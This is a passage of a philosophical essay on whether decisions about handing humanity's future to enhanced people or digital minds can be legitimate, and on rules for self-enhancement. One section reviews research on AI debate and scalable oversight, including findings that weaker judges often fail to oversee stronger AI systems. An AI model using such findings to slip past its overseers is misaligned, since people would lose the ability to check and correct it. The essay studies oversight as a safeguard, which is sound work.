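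If unenhanced people are a small minority, equal votes may give them no influence even if nobody misleads them. A reserved veto would give them some, but it would also let a few people block something everyone else wanted. Losing a vote is not normally an injustice, and the losers can try again at the next election. But if the majority votes to phase out unenhanced people, there may be none left to vote in a later election.

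## Can a decision be legitimate if most citizens cannot follow the reasons for it?

Suppose after fifty years of work, the enhanced deliberators announce that humanity should hand its future to digital minds. Their argument fills a library, and parts of it use concepts that no unenhanced person has. Everyone still has a vote, and the deliberators offer to answer questions, but most people can't think of the right ones.

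A decision is legitimate if the people who make it have the right to decide for everyone, including those who disagree. The deliberators may think they have this right because they understand the matter better than anyone else.

### The case for letting better reasoners decide

*Estlund on Epistocracy* sets out a famous argument for epistocracy, which is rule by those who know more:

1. Political questions have true answers.
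2. Only a small elite knows those answers.
3. If political questions have true answers, the people who know them should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

Some claims about digital minds are plainly true or false, and if enhancement works at all, enhanced people will be right about them more often than the public, as doctors are about how to treat a heart attack. If enhanced people were right nine times in ten and a popular vote was right six times in ten, letting the public decide would mean three extra mistakes in every ten decisions. This makes two common defenses of democracy look unpromising here. One is that politics is a matter of preference, with no true answers to know, and the other is that ordinary people know as much as the elite does.

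### "What makes you boss?"

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), the philosopher David Estlund grants that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know more about them, but he denies that those people should therefore rule. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, so a surgeon may not force an operation on a man even when the surgeon is right that he needs it. Estlund's reply to the would-be expert ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and he calls the inference from knowing more to having the right to rule the expert/boss fallacy.

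He asks us to suppose that one religion is true. If those who know best should rule, its followers may rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt that the followers know anything. Most of us would reject that even if we were told that the religion was true.

Estlund requires a justification for political power to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. The view that one race should rule the others is not qualified, so objections based on it do not count. But a qualified view can still be mistaken, so someone who reasonably doubts the experts can block their claim to rule even if the doubt is wrong.

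*The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund's contribution to a Cato Unbound exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, explains how a reasonable citizen could suspect that educated people share some trait that narrows their moral vision. Researchers know to check for race, class, gender and religion, but there may be other traits that nobody has thought of yet. Estlund doesn't claim that there are any. A citizen could more easily suspect this of enhanced people, because the treatment that made them cleverer may also have altered what they care about.

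Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" sounds like a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought the acceptability requirement came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. That charge is partly fair, because the requirement depends heavily on who counts as reasonable. If enhanced people decided that, they might sincerely dismiss every doubt about themselves as confusion. But Caplan's first point assumes that the speaker does know best, which the listener can't establish.

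*Authority and Expertise* reaches a similar conclusion without any special requirement of acceptability. It holds that an expert's authority makes sense when it corrects for the other person's unreliability, but not if obeying the expert brings back much the same problem. A hiker with no sense of direction should follow a guide, but if she is equally bad at telling guides from impostors, trying to follow a guide won't get her home. Similarly, someone who distrusts her own judgement about what matters would have to use that judgement to decide which enhanced people to obey.

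The quality of decisions still matters. Estlund points out that if fairness were all we wanted, we could replace elections with coin flips. His model is the jury trial, where a guilty verdict binds the jailer even if it is wrong, because trials tend to get things right and reasonable people can see that they do. A more accurate method might exist, but it wouldn't have the same authority unless reasonable people could accept it too. Enhanced deliberators could therefore have a large part in a legitimate procedure without making the decision, as expert witnesses do in a trial.

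### Trusting experts about means and about ends

A patient who lets his surgeon choose the stitches trusts her about means. If he also lets her choose between two comfortable years and five painful ones for him, he is trusting her about ends as well, and most surgeons would ask him to make that choice himself.

Succession raises some questions about means, such as whether the digital minds would be conscious or would keep a promise to leave Earth alone. Unenhanced people could sensibly defer to somebody better informed on these questions.

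The public can leave a bridge's calculations to engineers because nearly everyone wants the bridge to stay up. Whether humanity should have successors depends mostly on what the future is for, and people disagree about that. Two sisters might both accept the deliberators' estimate that there is a 95% chance the successors would be conscious and happy. One supports succession because she wants as much happiness as possible. The other opposes it because she wants people to go on existing, and she doesn't think the happiness of others would make up for humanity's absence. The sisters would still disagree if the estimate were 100%.

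If there are moral facts, enhanced people might also know more about which ends to pursue. Estlund's reply covers that case, because he grants that some people have moral expertise and still asks what gives them authority.

Questions that seem to be about means can also depend on judgments about ends. "Is the handover safe?" sounds technical, but experts might call it safe because nobody would die violently, while assuming that it does no harm if people gradually stop having children. Citizens who defer to those experts also accept their judgment about ends, without noticing.

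Carter (2017) suggests in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement* that good thinkers have to rely on other people and on technology, but only up to the point where they would lose the ability to direct their own thinking. A woman who asks an enhanced adviser whether uploads feel pain is still directing her own thinking, but she is no longer doing so if she asks him what she should want for the future and simply adopts his answer.

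### Lafont on blind deference

Estlund's objection is that nobody appointed the experts. Cristina Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, is also worried about people who appoint them freely. She distinguishes three ways in which deference can be blind:

- **Politically blind:** someone has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would make herself if she thought about it with the relevant information.
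- **Reflectively blind:** she has no reason at all for choosing this person to defer to.
- **Informationally blind:** she knows nothing about the subject.

Ignorance of the subject does the least damage to citizens' control over a decision. A farmer who knows nothing about monetary policy can keep some control over it by electing a representative who shares her interests and aims. Lafont objects to deference that is politically blind. An unenhanced woman might have excellent reasons for choosing deliberators who had passed every test of reasoning anyone could devise, but her deference would still be politically blind if she had no idea whether they would decide as she would.

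The political theorist Jane Mansbridge suggests that deference isn't blind as long as people authorise it and can withdraw that authorisation. Lafont answers that citizens who authorise a dictator don't live in a democracy, even if they could dismiss him later. Mansbridge's suggestion is even weaker for succession, because once the handover is complete there may be nobody left to withdraw the authorisation.

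Enhanced deliberators might reply, like galaxy Joe, that any unenhanced person would agree with them if she had a much larger brain, so her deference isn't blind. But Lafont means what people would endorse based on their own interests, values and aims, and a person who needs a different mind to reach the conclusion may not be basing it on her own.

She also thinks that people with power owe a justification to the people they coerce, however wrong those people seem. A mother who forbids her son to text while driving may be certain that his objections are silly, but she should still answer them so that he can come to accept the rule for himself. If she forbids him to eat a vegan diet, answering his objections properly may show her that he was right. Ignoring people with hopeless theories can be efficient in science, but in politics those people have to live under the result.

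### How much explanation is enough?

Rule by enhanced people would resemble what Danaher calls algocracy, in which computer algorithms shape public decisions and limit how people can take part in them. *The Threat of Algocracy* distinguishes the complaint that such systems are hidden from the complaint that they are opaque, meaning that people couldn't understand them even with full access. Enhanced deliberators could be opaque in this sense even if they broadcast every meeting.

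Danaher describes an Amazon warehouse in which an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so books may sit next to kettles. The workers know that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. He fears that government could come to work the same way. Legitimate procedures, he argues, must let people take part and understand what is happening. Citizens don't need every detail, but they must be able to examine and challenge the factors that produce the system's results, not just be told that the results are good.

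He doesn't conclude that we should abolish such systems, because some do a great deal of good, such as those that catch tax evaders. The trade may be worth making in tax enforcement, where auditors can correct a mistake the following year.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity makes human government illegitimate only because it leads officials to violate duties they owe the public, not because opacity is wrong in itself, and algorithms don't seem to have such duties. This may be a good defence of an algorithm, but enhanced people could hardly use it, since they can owe explanations like anybody else.

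Seth Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that those who govern must use their power for good ends, in the right way, and with the right to use it. Reasonably competent citizens must also be able to find out whether those in power have that right and are using it properly. Lazar imagines a town that has a computer secretly choose 100 litter constables and keeps no record of them. A stranger then orders you to pick up some litter. He may be a constable, but neither of you can show it, and Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority. Lazar compares authorising a power without knowing what it will do to consenting to something without knowing what it is.

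A decision could meet Lazar's requirement even if most citizens couldn't follow all the reasons for it. The powerful owe their explanations mainly to the political community as a whole, so they needn't explain every step to every citizen, provided they could explain themselves if asked. How detailed the explanation should be depends partly on the stakes. For millions of small decisions, it may be enough to explain how the system works. Succession is a single enormous decision, so the deliberators would have to explain the decision itself, and citizens would need some way to check the explanation.

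### How a weaker judge can check a stronger reasoner

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 is tedious. Trying the prime numbers in order takes twenty-three attempts. But if a cleverer friend says "83 and 97", one multiplication shows that she is right. The person checking doesn't need to know how she found the numbers, or whether she is honest.

Some answers can be checked through a conversation but not in one step. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a woman says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she sees no difference, she has an even chance of guessing correctly each time, and less than a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. If she is right twenty times in a row, he can be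 confident that the balls differ, even though he will never see the difference.

In an interactive proof, a checker verifies an answer by asking random questions. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker with modest computing power can use this method to verify answers to a very wide range of problems, including many that the checker could probably never solve.

The same test might work on a posthuman who said that two digital minds differed in a way no unenhanced person could detect. It could show that she detected a difference, but not that the difference was important.

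A judge can also have two experts check each other. Suppose two accountants disagree about the total of 1,024 payments, and the judge has no time to add them up. She asks each accountant for the totals of the first and second halves, and checks that his two answers add up to his grand total. Since the accountants disagree about the whole, they must disagree about at least one half. She picks a half they disagree about and repeats the question. After ten rounds they disagree about a single payment, and she looks at the receipt.

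In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using this idea to supervise AI. Two AI systems would argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge would decide between them. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

### Do weaker judges get it right?

In the 2018 paper's experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters took turns revealing them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one.

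Later researchers used questions about long stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. In a 2022 study by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, short written debates didn't help the judges. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates between people who had read the story and could quote from it. They compared these debates with advice from a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models.

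| Experiment | Judge | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) | Program shown six pixels | 59.4% (random pixels) | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People who hadn't read the story | 74% (one expert) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | People who hadn't read the story | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Weaker language models | 48% (no help) | 76% |

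These are good results, but in all of them the debaters could see something the judge couldn't. A quotation can close that gap in information, but a gap in intelligence may be harder to close. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for either side. But when they had the same information as the debaters and were only worse at reasoning, they didn't consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

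*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, is more worrying for anyone who wants to apply this to succession. It estimated how well weaker AI systems could oversee ones 400 points stronger on chess's Elo scale. A player with that advantage is expected to score about ten points for every one her opponent scores. Oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game, but only 9 to 14% of the time in three other games, one of which involved finding a hidden weakness in computer code. The gap between a person and a radical posthuman could be much larger.

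Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19. Those who heard two AI advisers argue were about 10 percentage points more accurate than those who heard only one. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs but only about 5 for sceptics. Many people would come to a debate about succession with much stronger convictions than those sceptics had about COVID-19.

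### Where checking fails

A receipt settled the accountants' dispute, but a dispute about succession would often depend on a value premise that no document can settle, such as how bad it would be if there were no more people but everyone who did exist was happy. Debate can still clear away disagreements about fact and show citizens which value the conclusion depends on. An unenhanced person may be no worse than the debaters at judging whether to accept that value.

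An honest debater may also be sure that a million-step argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. The judge then sees a confident claim on one side and a vague complaint on the other. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras described a form of debate that avoids this problem in theory, under certain assumptions about the arguments.

The problem is harder when the judge lacks the concepts she would need to follow the reasons. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer imagines people who exist to serve ants, as we might want a superintelligent AI to serve us. In one version, the people may do only things that ants would recognise. When a fungus spreads, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use a fungicide, and the colonies die. In another, they may do whatever gives them the satisfaction of protecting ants, so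 they breed vast numbers of anteaters to kill them. The ants can't object, because they have no concept of an anteater farm. In a third, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences debates what the ants would want if they understood physics, and it isn't clear that the question has an answer.

Conitzer sets aside the possibility of enhanced humans, but the comparison would also apply to unenhanced people living under radical posthumans. It doesn't apply to moderate enhancement, because a historian with an excellent memory can explain her reasons to her neighbours.

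Conitzer doesn't see how anyone could be confident that people, given enough time and help, could come to understand everything important. An optimist might argue that they could because, unlike ants, they have language and culture. Conitzer finds this more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already close to the maximum, but after a century, physicists still have trouble forming an intuitive picture of quantum mechanics.

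Still, an unenhanced person doesn't need new concepts to ask whether there will be any people in a thousand years, or whether her grandchildren will be free to have children. If the deliberators can't answer such questions plainly, that is a reason to refuse their plan, even if it has other merits that nobody can explain to her.

Speed is the last difficulty. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a living brain would live through about 2.7 years in one of our days, so a six-week referendum campaign would give it about 115 years to think. If it wrote five pages in each of its own days, it would produce 5,000 pages in one of ours. A person reading 250 pages a day would need twenty days to read them, and in that time the emulation would write another 100,000.

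Debate helps a little, because a judge need only read the part in dispute. Having the fast thinkers wait is a better answer. A long reflection doesn't require citizens to decide at an emulation's pace, and an emulation that finds the wait unbearable could run more slowly or pause. This works only as long as the fast thinkers can't act without permission, because otherwise they may finish acting before anyone has read much of their reasoning.

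### Are the stakes too high for a vote?

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that taking decisions away from humans would be a small harm compared with the potential gains. He wants to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments, once people have tested them and have strong evidence that they aren't pursuing hidden aims. Much of his reasoning would apply equally well to enhanced people.

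He expects nearly all future minds to be digital. If humans keep control, they may neglect those minds, as they have neglected other beings unlike themselves, and far more beings would be shut out of politics than if AIs took over. He estimates that a handoff could benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a say, and thinks one person's vote is surely worth less than that. He also suspects that democratic participation is valuable only because of the decisions it produces, pointing out that we don't ask people who know nothing about cancer to help choose which treatments to develop.

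He thinks giving humans a veto wouldn't help. If a beginner could veto chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, Carlsen would play worse.

A democrat can reply that Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, and the rules of chess define winning. Succession is more like Carlsen wanting to bet the beginner's house on the game, which she can refuse even if she doesn't understand chess.

The size of the stakes also cannot settle the matter alone. Suppose that handing over power would make the future a trillion units better if the new rulers' values were sound, and a trillion units worse if they were subtly wrong. If the odds are even, the expected gain is zero, and it stays at zero if we replace the trillion with a quadrillion. The result depends on how reliable the rulers are. If they had a 90% chance of being sound, the expected gain would be enormous, but it would also be worth taking time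 to show other people that the figure was right. Bentham's Bulldog is considering a period of very rapid change in which there might be no time to persuade anyone, and his argument is stronger there than in a long reflection that begins only once humanity is safe.

He doubts that persuasion would work even with plenty of time, because people who conclude that eating meat is wrong seldom stop eating it. If he is right, letting humans decide could mean losing something wonderful forever, and a democrat has to admit that this counts against letting them decide. Estlund similarly admits that a group of experts might be more accurate than any democracy. But a prediction that people will say no is a poor reason to think that nobody needs to ask them.

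The point about digital minds is the hardest to answer. If billions of them already existed, a human-only vote would be very difficult to justify to them, and they would surely include many reasonable points of view. We could protect them from cruelty without giving them control of everything, but that might not satisfy them. This is a reason to decide about succession before creating them. Bentham's Bulldog says that giving digital minds political rights would eventually let them make nearly all decisions, because there would be so many of them. Citizens should therefore treat a proposal to grant those rights as a proposal for succession.

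He also offers a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Many people might accept this, and they could understand it without any unfamiliar concepts. One of Conitzer's stories suggests a reason for caution. In it, humans fill the galaxy but treat the anthill as sacred, so the ants stay safe on Earth and never learn that there was anywhere else to go.

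### What participation could still mean

Unenhanced people could take part in the decision without following the whole argument, in at least four ways.

Citizens could set the question by insisting that every proposal state in ordinary language what would happen to people now alive, whether there would be people in later centuries, and whether anyone could reverse the decision. This would prevent the deliberators from hiding a choice about goals in a technical report. It wouldn't help citizens think of options they lack the concepts for, so the enhanced deliberators would still need to be able to suggest some.

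Citizens could **choose representatives** to study the arguments full time and question the deliberators. By Lafont's test, voters would need some reason to expect these representatives to decide as the voters themselves would. That favours people whose values the voters know and who are unenhanced or only moderately enhanced. Choosing ordinary people by lot would not be enough. Lafont thinks that asking citizens to obey a random sample of the public demands just as much blind obedience as asking them to obey the majority, and she would rather have such panels inform the public debate than replace it. Representatives could also hire rival enhanced experts and make them debate, as the judge did with the accountants.

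Citizens could hold a veto. This requires the least understanding, since someone can reasonably refuse a plan just because nobody has managed to explain it to her. People can also reconsider a refusal later. But a veto can do harm if digital minds already exist and are suffering under human rule, and a permanent veto would let the people of one century bind everyone after them.

Citizens could also **consent to a procedure** and accept whatever it decided, as people accept trial by jury before they know the verdict. Estlund argues that it would be wrong to refuse consent to a reasonably accurate jury system, and that people who wrongly refuse are bound by it anyway. It is difficult to see why refusing would be wrong here, because humanity doesn't need successors the way a society needs courts. So people would have to actually consent, and by Lazar's standard their consent would have to be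 informed, so they would need to know from the beginning that the procedure might end in their own replacement.

Consent also weakens if the reflection lasts for centuries. The people who agreed to the procedure would be dead by the time it produced a verdict, and the people who might be replaced as a result would never have agreed to it. They could fairly ask for a new vote on the procedure, or at least a veto over its result.

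## What rules could govern self-improvement while the question is open?

Any procedure that people consented to would need rules about enhancement, because the deliberators could change a lot before they decided. Ord argues that humanity shouldn't take bold and possibly irreversible steps until it is confident of the broad shape of its goal, and he gives genetic improvement of our biology as an example. The simplest rule would be to forbid all enhancement until humanity has decided about successors, but that ban might never end if Bostrom is right that human brains may be unable to settle the big questions. The alternatives allow some enhancement, with safeguards.

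### Small steps with waiting periods

Deliberators could make one moderate change at a time and wait, perhaps for twenty years, before considering the next. Suppose an upgrade will eventually damage some users' judgement, and each year those who have not yet shown the damage have a 10% chance of showing it. A one-year trial would reveal about 10% of the cases, and a twenty-year trial about 88%.

Waiting may lose very little of the future's value. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed using debate to supervise AI, guesses that each year's delay in settling space loses about a billionth of it. At that rate, a hundred upgrades with twenty-year waits would take 2,000 years and lose two millionths. But someone could die while waiting for a treatment that would have saved her.

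Upgrading people in stages mainly guards against replacement, because nobody has to break suddenly with their past and people can stop at any stage. But minds can drift a long way even if each one approves of the next, so people would have to compare every upgraded mind with the original as well as with the one before it.

A waiting period for uploads would also need a speed limit, because fast uploads could defeat its purpose. An upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would experience 20,000 years during a twenty-year pause, and its values might change more in that time than they had during the upgrade.

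### Earlier versions as judges

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, discuss how an institution could use advanced AI to keep its goals unchanged for millions of years. One method is to store a mind that has the right values and start it up again whenever a hard decision arises, before it has had any chance to drift. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares a similar scheme to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the arrival of advanced AI could affect the long-term future.)

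If a deliberator was an upload, technicians could save a copy before each upgrade and later ask it to judge the upgraded version. The copy would first have to catch up on what had happened, and the briefing might change its mind. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore suggest reviving several copies, briefing them in different ways and letting them discuss the decision. They describe three signs that a mind's values have drifted:

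1. Its wishes plainly contradict values that the original stated clearly.
2. A less-informed version hears an accurate summary of those wishes and is confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken.
3. Its judgement depends on something it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

These checks are aimed at bias, but they also help a little with replacement, because the people who began the reflection could still object.

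Finnveden and colleagues point out that an accurate summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible. For example, "Strangers drugged a child and cut open her chest" accurately describes a heart operation. So the revived judges would need strict rules about what counts as a fair summary, or would need to be very sure before declaring that something had gone wrong.

Another problem is that the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton might disagree about what the Constitution allows, and Madison's answer might depend on the year he was stored. In 1791 Madison argued that Congress had no constitutional power to create a national bank, while Hamilton argued that it did. In 1816, as president, Madison signed a law creating one.

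A revived copy of a person would presumably be a person too, so switching her off after she answered might be close to killing her. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that repeatedly resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems. If the copies were all kept alive instead, a hundred upgrades with ten revived judges each would add a thousand people. For someone with a biological brain, the nearest substitute for a revived copy is an upgrade that can be switched off, so that she can judge the question with and without it.

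An institution that greatly feared value drift could always side with a person's earlier version, or even forbid any philosophy that might change someone's mind. That would keep its values stable, but people in a long reflection need to be able to change their minds. Earlier versions should be able to raise an alarm and demand an explanation, but not to restore the old values on their own authority.

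### A veto for unenhanced people

Unenhanced people could have the right to block both upgrades for the deliberators and the final verdict on succession. This is the most direct answer to exclusion. It also offers some protection against replacement, because nobody could complete a handover without the agreement of people who were still plainly human.

But the makeup of the unenhanced group changes as people leave it. Suppose that on the island where 300 people favour digital successors and 700 oppose them, the unenhanced can veto succession if three-quarters of them agree. At first only 70% oppose succession, so they can't block it. Once 250 people have volunteered for enhancement, 630 of the remaining 750, or 84%, are opponents. They can now block succession, though nobody has changed their mind. If nearly everyone eventually chose enhancement, a few families might hold the veto, and others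 could bribe or threaten them.

The islanders could instead choose a panel by lot before anyone volunteered, and pay its members to stay unenhanced for a fixed term. The panel would probably start out fairly representative. But its members might be giving up something valuable, so the terms would have to be short, with exceptions for medical treatment. Lafont's objection to obeying a random sample of citizens would apply too, so it might be better to let the panel delay a proposal and force a general vote than make the final decision.

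### Several groups with different enhancements

Organisers could randomly assign volunteers to treatments from different makers, so that a fault in one treatment wouldn't affect everybody. They could also ask each group to write down its verdict before hearing the others'.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that succession would be good. She thinks any one group has a 95% chance of endorsing it if it is good and a 60% chance if it is bad.

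| Verdicts | Probability that succession is good |
|---|---|
| One group endorses it | 40% |
| Three groups endorse it, with independent errors | 63% |
| Three groups endorse it, but all share the same fault | Still about 40% |
| Two endorse it and one rejects it, with independent errors | 12% |

A single rejection has such a large effect because, on her assumptions, a group would hardly ever reject a good succession.

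Real groups would not be fully independent. They might have read the same books, consulted the same AI advisers or heard rumours about each other's conclusions. An unenhanced group given the same time and arguments would be a useful comparison. If it reached the same verdict, people could be more confident that enhancement hadn't produced it. None of this would help with exclusion, since three groups could agree while everyone else had no say.

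### Reasoning aids before changes to motives

The deliberators could begin with aids they can stop using, such as software that checks arguments for errors. They could then try treatments for memory and concentration, but leave their motives unchanged until they reach a verdict. This order reduces the risk of bias, because indirect enhancements are easier for both sides to accept than direct ones. Christiano similarly expects people to change what they dislike about themselves, but very gingerly and piece by piece.

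The order might fail because no part of the brain stores only values, so a treatment for memory could also change motives. If the main fault in human judgement is selfishness, better reasoning might just help selfish people argue more persuasively.

Some changes to motives would be especially hard to undo. Forethought gives the example of someone who chooses to want to obey a particular religious teacher and to want to keep that desire. There might also be strong social pressure to adopt such unshakeable loyalties. The deliberators could ban any upgrade that made people unwilling to reverse it, but that rule would be too broad, because it would also cover attachments like parents' love for their children, which few parents would agree to give up. A better test would be whether the person can still understand and respond to reasons for reversing the upgrade.

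### Limits on copying

A limit on copying would stop one upload from excluding everyone else by outvoting them. It would also reduce bias, because a thousand copies of one philosopher might look like a thousand independent experts who agreed. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Copies of one person could also fill institutions through good intentions, if every committee asked for a copy of the same wise and popular woman.

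People might hide their copies. The limit on copying would also conflict with using earlier versions of people as judges, which depends on copying. An exception for judges could resolve this conflict, but it would give anyone who wanted more copies of herself a reason to call them judges.

### Agreeing in advance what would count as failure

Medical researchers often decide before a trial begins what would make them stop it. Deliberators could do the same before an upgrade. For example, they might agree that the upgrade has failed if its users endorse successors who would live in constant pain, or can no longer name anything that would be lost if there were no more people.

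Listing warning signs before an upgrade would help stop upgraded people from simply approving their own changes, since the upgrade would be judged by standards people held before it. But nobody could list every possible failure, and clever people might be good at explaining away a warning sign. Under a very strict list, moral progress could also count as damage. So a sign on the list should lead to a pause and an inquiry, not automatic reversal, and people without the upgrade should decide whether the sign has appeared.

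### Gloor's reflection environments

Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, considers what reflecting under ideal conditions would involve. He distinguishes a person's reflection environment (the options she has) from her reflection strategy (how she uses them).

His favourite environment is something like a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser that tries to be neutral. The person can run experiments on emulated copies of herself. Two copies might read the same philosophers in different orders, and others might have augmented minds or experience new emotions. The copies report what they learned, and she can let one of them make the final decision.

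Gloor lists several pitfalls, which people could avoid at least in theory:

- The strangeness of the place might cause a breakdown, or make someone settle on her values hastily just to be finished.
- Her copies might refuse to cooperate.
- Outsiders might simulate her environment to find ways of influencing her conclusions.
- She might start an experiment about pleasure and spend centuries in it, forgetting her ideals.
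- An argument might persuade people by exploiting a weakness in human minds.
- The adviser might steer her while appearing neutral.

Other difficulties are unavoidable, because somebody has to make a judgement call and every option affects the result. A person who reflects alone may become lonely, but if her family joins her, she may give extra weight to what they value. Removing poverty and war would let her think calmly, but would also remove the desperation that leads some people to devote their lives to a cause. She would also have to decide whether to trust an augmented version of herself.

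In a long reflection, ordinary life would continue around the deliberators, so they would still see urgent problems. But somebody would have to decide whether the deliberators should live among unenhanced people, and that decision could affect their verdict.

Gloor concludes that a person's values may be "under-defined", meaning that different runs of the process could leave her with different values and no fact would determine which were really hers. He compares this to becoming athletically fit, which could mean training like a marathon runner or a sprinter. Also, no single moment is correct for everyone to stop exploring and form firm convictions.

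He asks why someone competent to make all these judgement calls at the start shouldn't also form some moral convictions then. After all, people are more used to moral questions than to designing experiments on copies of themselves. This bears on Stocker's objection, which implied that people with poor judgement would have to choose how to improve the judges. If unenhanced people can make that choice well, they are probably not hopeless at thinking about succession either.

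The reply isn't conclusive, because choosing a good method can be easier than finding the answer. Someone who is bad at arithmetic can pick a reliable calculator by trying it on sums she already knows. Ethics has fewer answers that everyone knows, though "don't create minds that live in constant pain" might be one.

### Comparing many possible reflections

If different runs of the long reflection could end differently, one response is to consider many of them together. A commenter on the long reflection suggests letting participants in the possible runs judge, much as voters might, which runs are legitimate, until their judgements stop changing. They would presumably withdraw support from a run in which a hostile AI seized power. People could then try to prevent that from happening in the real reflection.

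This could show that a verdict depended on an accident, but it might not settle which verdict to accept. Suppose six runs split three to three over succession, and each approves only of the runs that agree with it. Whoever controls the process could break the tie by adding more runs of the kind they prefer, which is the same problem that copies raise.

The commenter also doubts that anyone could predict centuries of human thought without modelling the thinkers in so much detail that they mattered morally. The runs would then contain real people, and stopping one might harm them. A cheaper and safer version would be to let several existing communities reflect under different rules and compare their conclusions.

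### Should deliberation be separate from competition?

Even good rules would be hard to keep if people needed enhancement to hold on to their jobs or defend their country. Christiano worries that competition makes people into whatever wins, instead of letting them deliberate and become what they want to be.

Suppose Alice and Bob lead rival groups. They could pause their competition while they work out what they want, but they would have to halt economic development as well as war, because either could give one group an advantage. Christiano prefers to "decouple" thinking from competing. Alice and Bob would each have a trustworthy AI to earn money and provide protection, and after they had finished thinking, they would tell it how to use its influence. Neither would have to become smarter just to keep up with the other. This depends on the AIs doing what their owners want, which nobody can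 yet guarantee.

Christiano thinks many people should go on living recognisably human lives during this time, even if technology could make them much cleverer. The moral changes we trust most have come from people talking, gradually altering their customs and raising new generations. He considers these slowly changing people central to humanity's story, because their conclusions would determine what happened to the rest of the universe.

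Wei Dai doubts that deliberation would stay sound without competition. He suggests that the European Enlightenment's standards of argument spread largely through conquest, or because other societies copied them to avoid conquest or to become as rich. People also argue partly to display their intelligence and loyalty. Without outside pressure, standards of reasoning might drift like fashions.

Dai thinks the future will probably lose more than half of its potential value to bad deliberation. Christiano guesses it will lose 10% to mistakes that the wisest people now alive could avoid, and another 10% to mistakes that are harder to avoid. He thinks competition might prevent perhaps half of the easier mistakes but few of the harder ones. Both estimates are guesses, and Dai admits he has no direct evidence of permanent decline.

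Dai's doubt is still a good reason not to shelter enhanced deliberators completely. If they never suffered for being wrong, they could talk themselves into an absurd view and never abandon it. Christiano suggests keeping safer forms of competition, such as countries trying to be the best place to live. Rival groups of deliberators could also make predictions and lose standing when they were wrong, though this would test their factual beliefs much better than their values.

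Persuasion is harder to separate from competition, because the same conversation can help Alice understand Bob and help Bob manipulate her. People should also agree on rules about enhancement before any group is far ahead. Alice and Bob might promise to treat each other with respect while neither knows who will become more powerful, but once they both know, the stronger one has less reason to promise.

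### Who could enforce a limit?

Hanson thinks the long reflection is a very bad idea. People all over the world make similar small choices, and within a few decades these often add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require a powerful and intrusive world government, whereas preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic requires control over only a few dangerous activities. People would get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

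In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson makes a related complaint. MacAskill favours regulation to stop evolution from locking in civilisation's values, and Hanson thinks this remedy, too, depends on central power.

A limit on enhancement would be much narrower than a ban on irreversible change, since languages, religions and cities could go on changing. Brain surgery needs clinics and uploads need a lot of computing power, so inspectors could watch for both. But Hanson's argument applies well to genetic selection, where millions of parents might each make a modest choice and together transform the species. A country that secretly enhanced its scientists might also gain an advantage, so the limit might need inspections everywhere. Ord hopes that humanity can stay safe with only the bare minimum of international constraints, and a limit on enhancement could easily go beyond that.

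A less demanding rule would let adults enhance themselves and keep their single vote, but allow only people who had followed the safeguards to help prepare the official verdict. This would need far less policing and would protect the verdict from some kinds of bias, but it wouldn't prevent replacement if most of the population changed itself in the meantime.

### Keeping good futures open

MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal, viatopia, of which the long reflection is one possible version. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes it as a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares a society aiming for viatopia to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but can see that a good education will keep her options open.

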